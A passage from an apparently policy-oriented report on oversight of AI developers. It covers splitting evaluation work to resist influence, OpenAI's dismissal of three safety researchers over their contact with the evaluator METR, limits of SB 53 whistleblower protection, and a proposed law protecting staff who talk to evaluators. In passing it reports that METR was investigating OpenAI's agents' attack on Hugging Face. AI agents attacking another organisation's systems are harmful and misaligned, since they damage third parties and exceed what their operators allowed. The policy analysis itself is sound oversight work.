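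ARI's division of labour is the most convincing of these proposals. Residents could gather information, visiting specialists could run the tests, and the reviewer could assign a private laboratory to repeat any test that might lead to a refusal. A company or politician would then have to influence three groups with different employers and careers. The arrangement needs more people than CAISI has, so a new reviewer might have to start with the two or three largest developers.

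### Staff who talk to evaluators

Examiners and evaluators learn a lot from talking with the people who built the model. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about such conversations. Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called them a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of the violations.

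Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator it had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its short-term interests. They also feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

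The public cannot determine which side is right about the dismissals. Both could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now consult a lawyer before answering an evaluator's questions, and the evaluator will learn less.

Existing law might not protect them. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, and an ordinary answer about how a filter works is not a report of a catastrophic danger. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed whistleblower protection among ten gaps in the country's AI rules.

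A statute could let employees answer an evaluator's questions and volunteer safety information without asking a manager first. It should cover government examiners and any private evaluator the reviewer has assigned. Companies reasonably worry about leaks, particularly if the evaluator also works with a competitor, so they could require staff to use a secure channel and limit access to weights and training methods to named evaluators. The channel should keep a record that the reviewer can read but the employer cannot.

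The employer could still dismiss someone who sold secrets or sent them to a newspaper without good reason. But if it dismissed an employee within a year of a protected conversation, it would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, the standard American whistleblower law sets for airlines and public companies. An independent official should hear the case within 30 days, and the employee should stay on the payroll until then. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to show the official which policies the three researchers broke, and the researchers could have responded.
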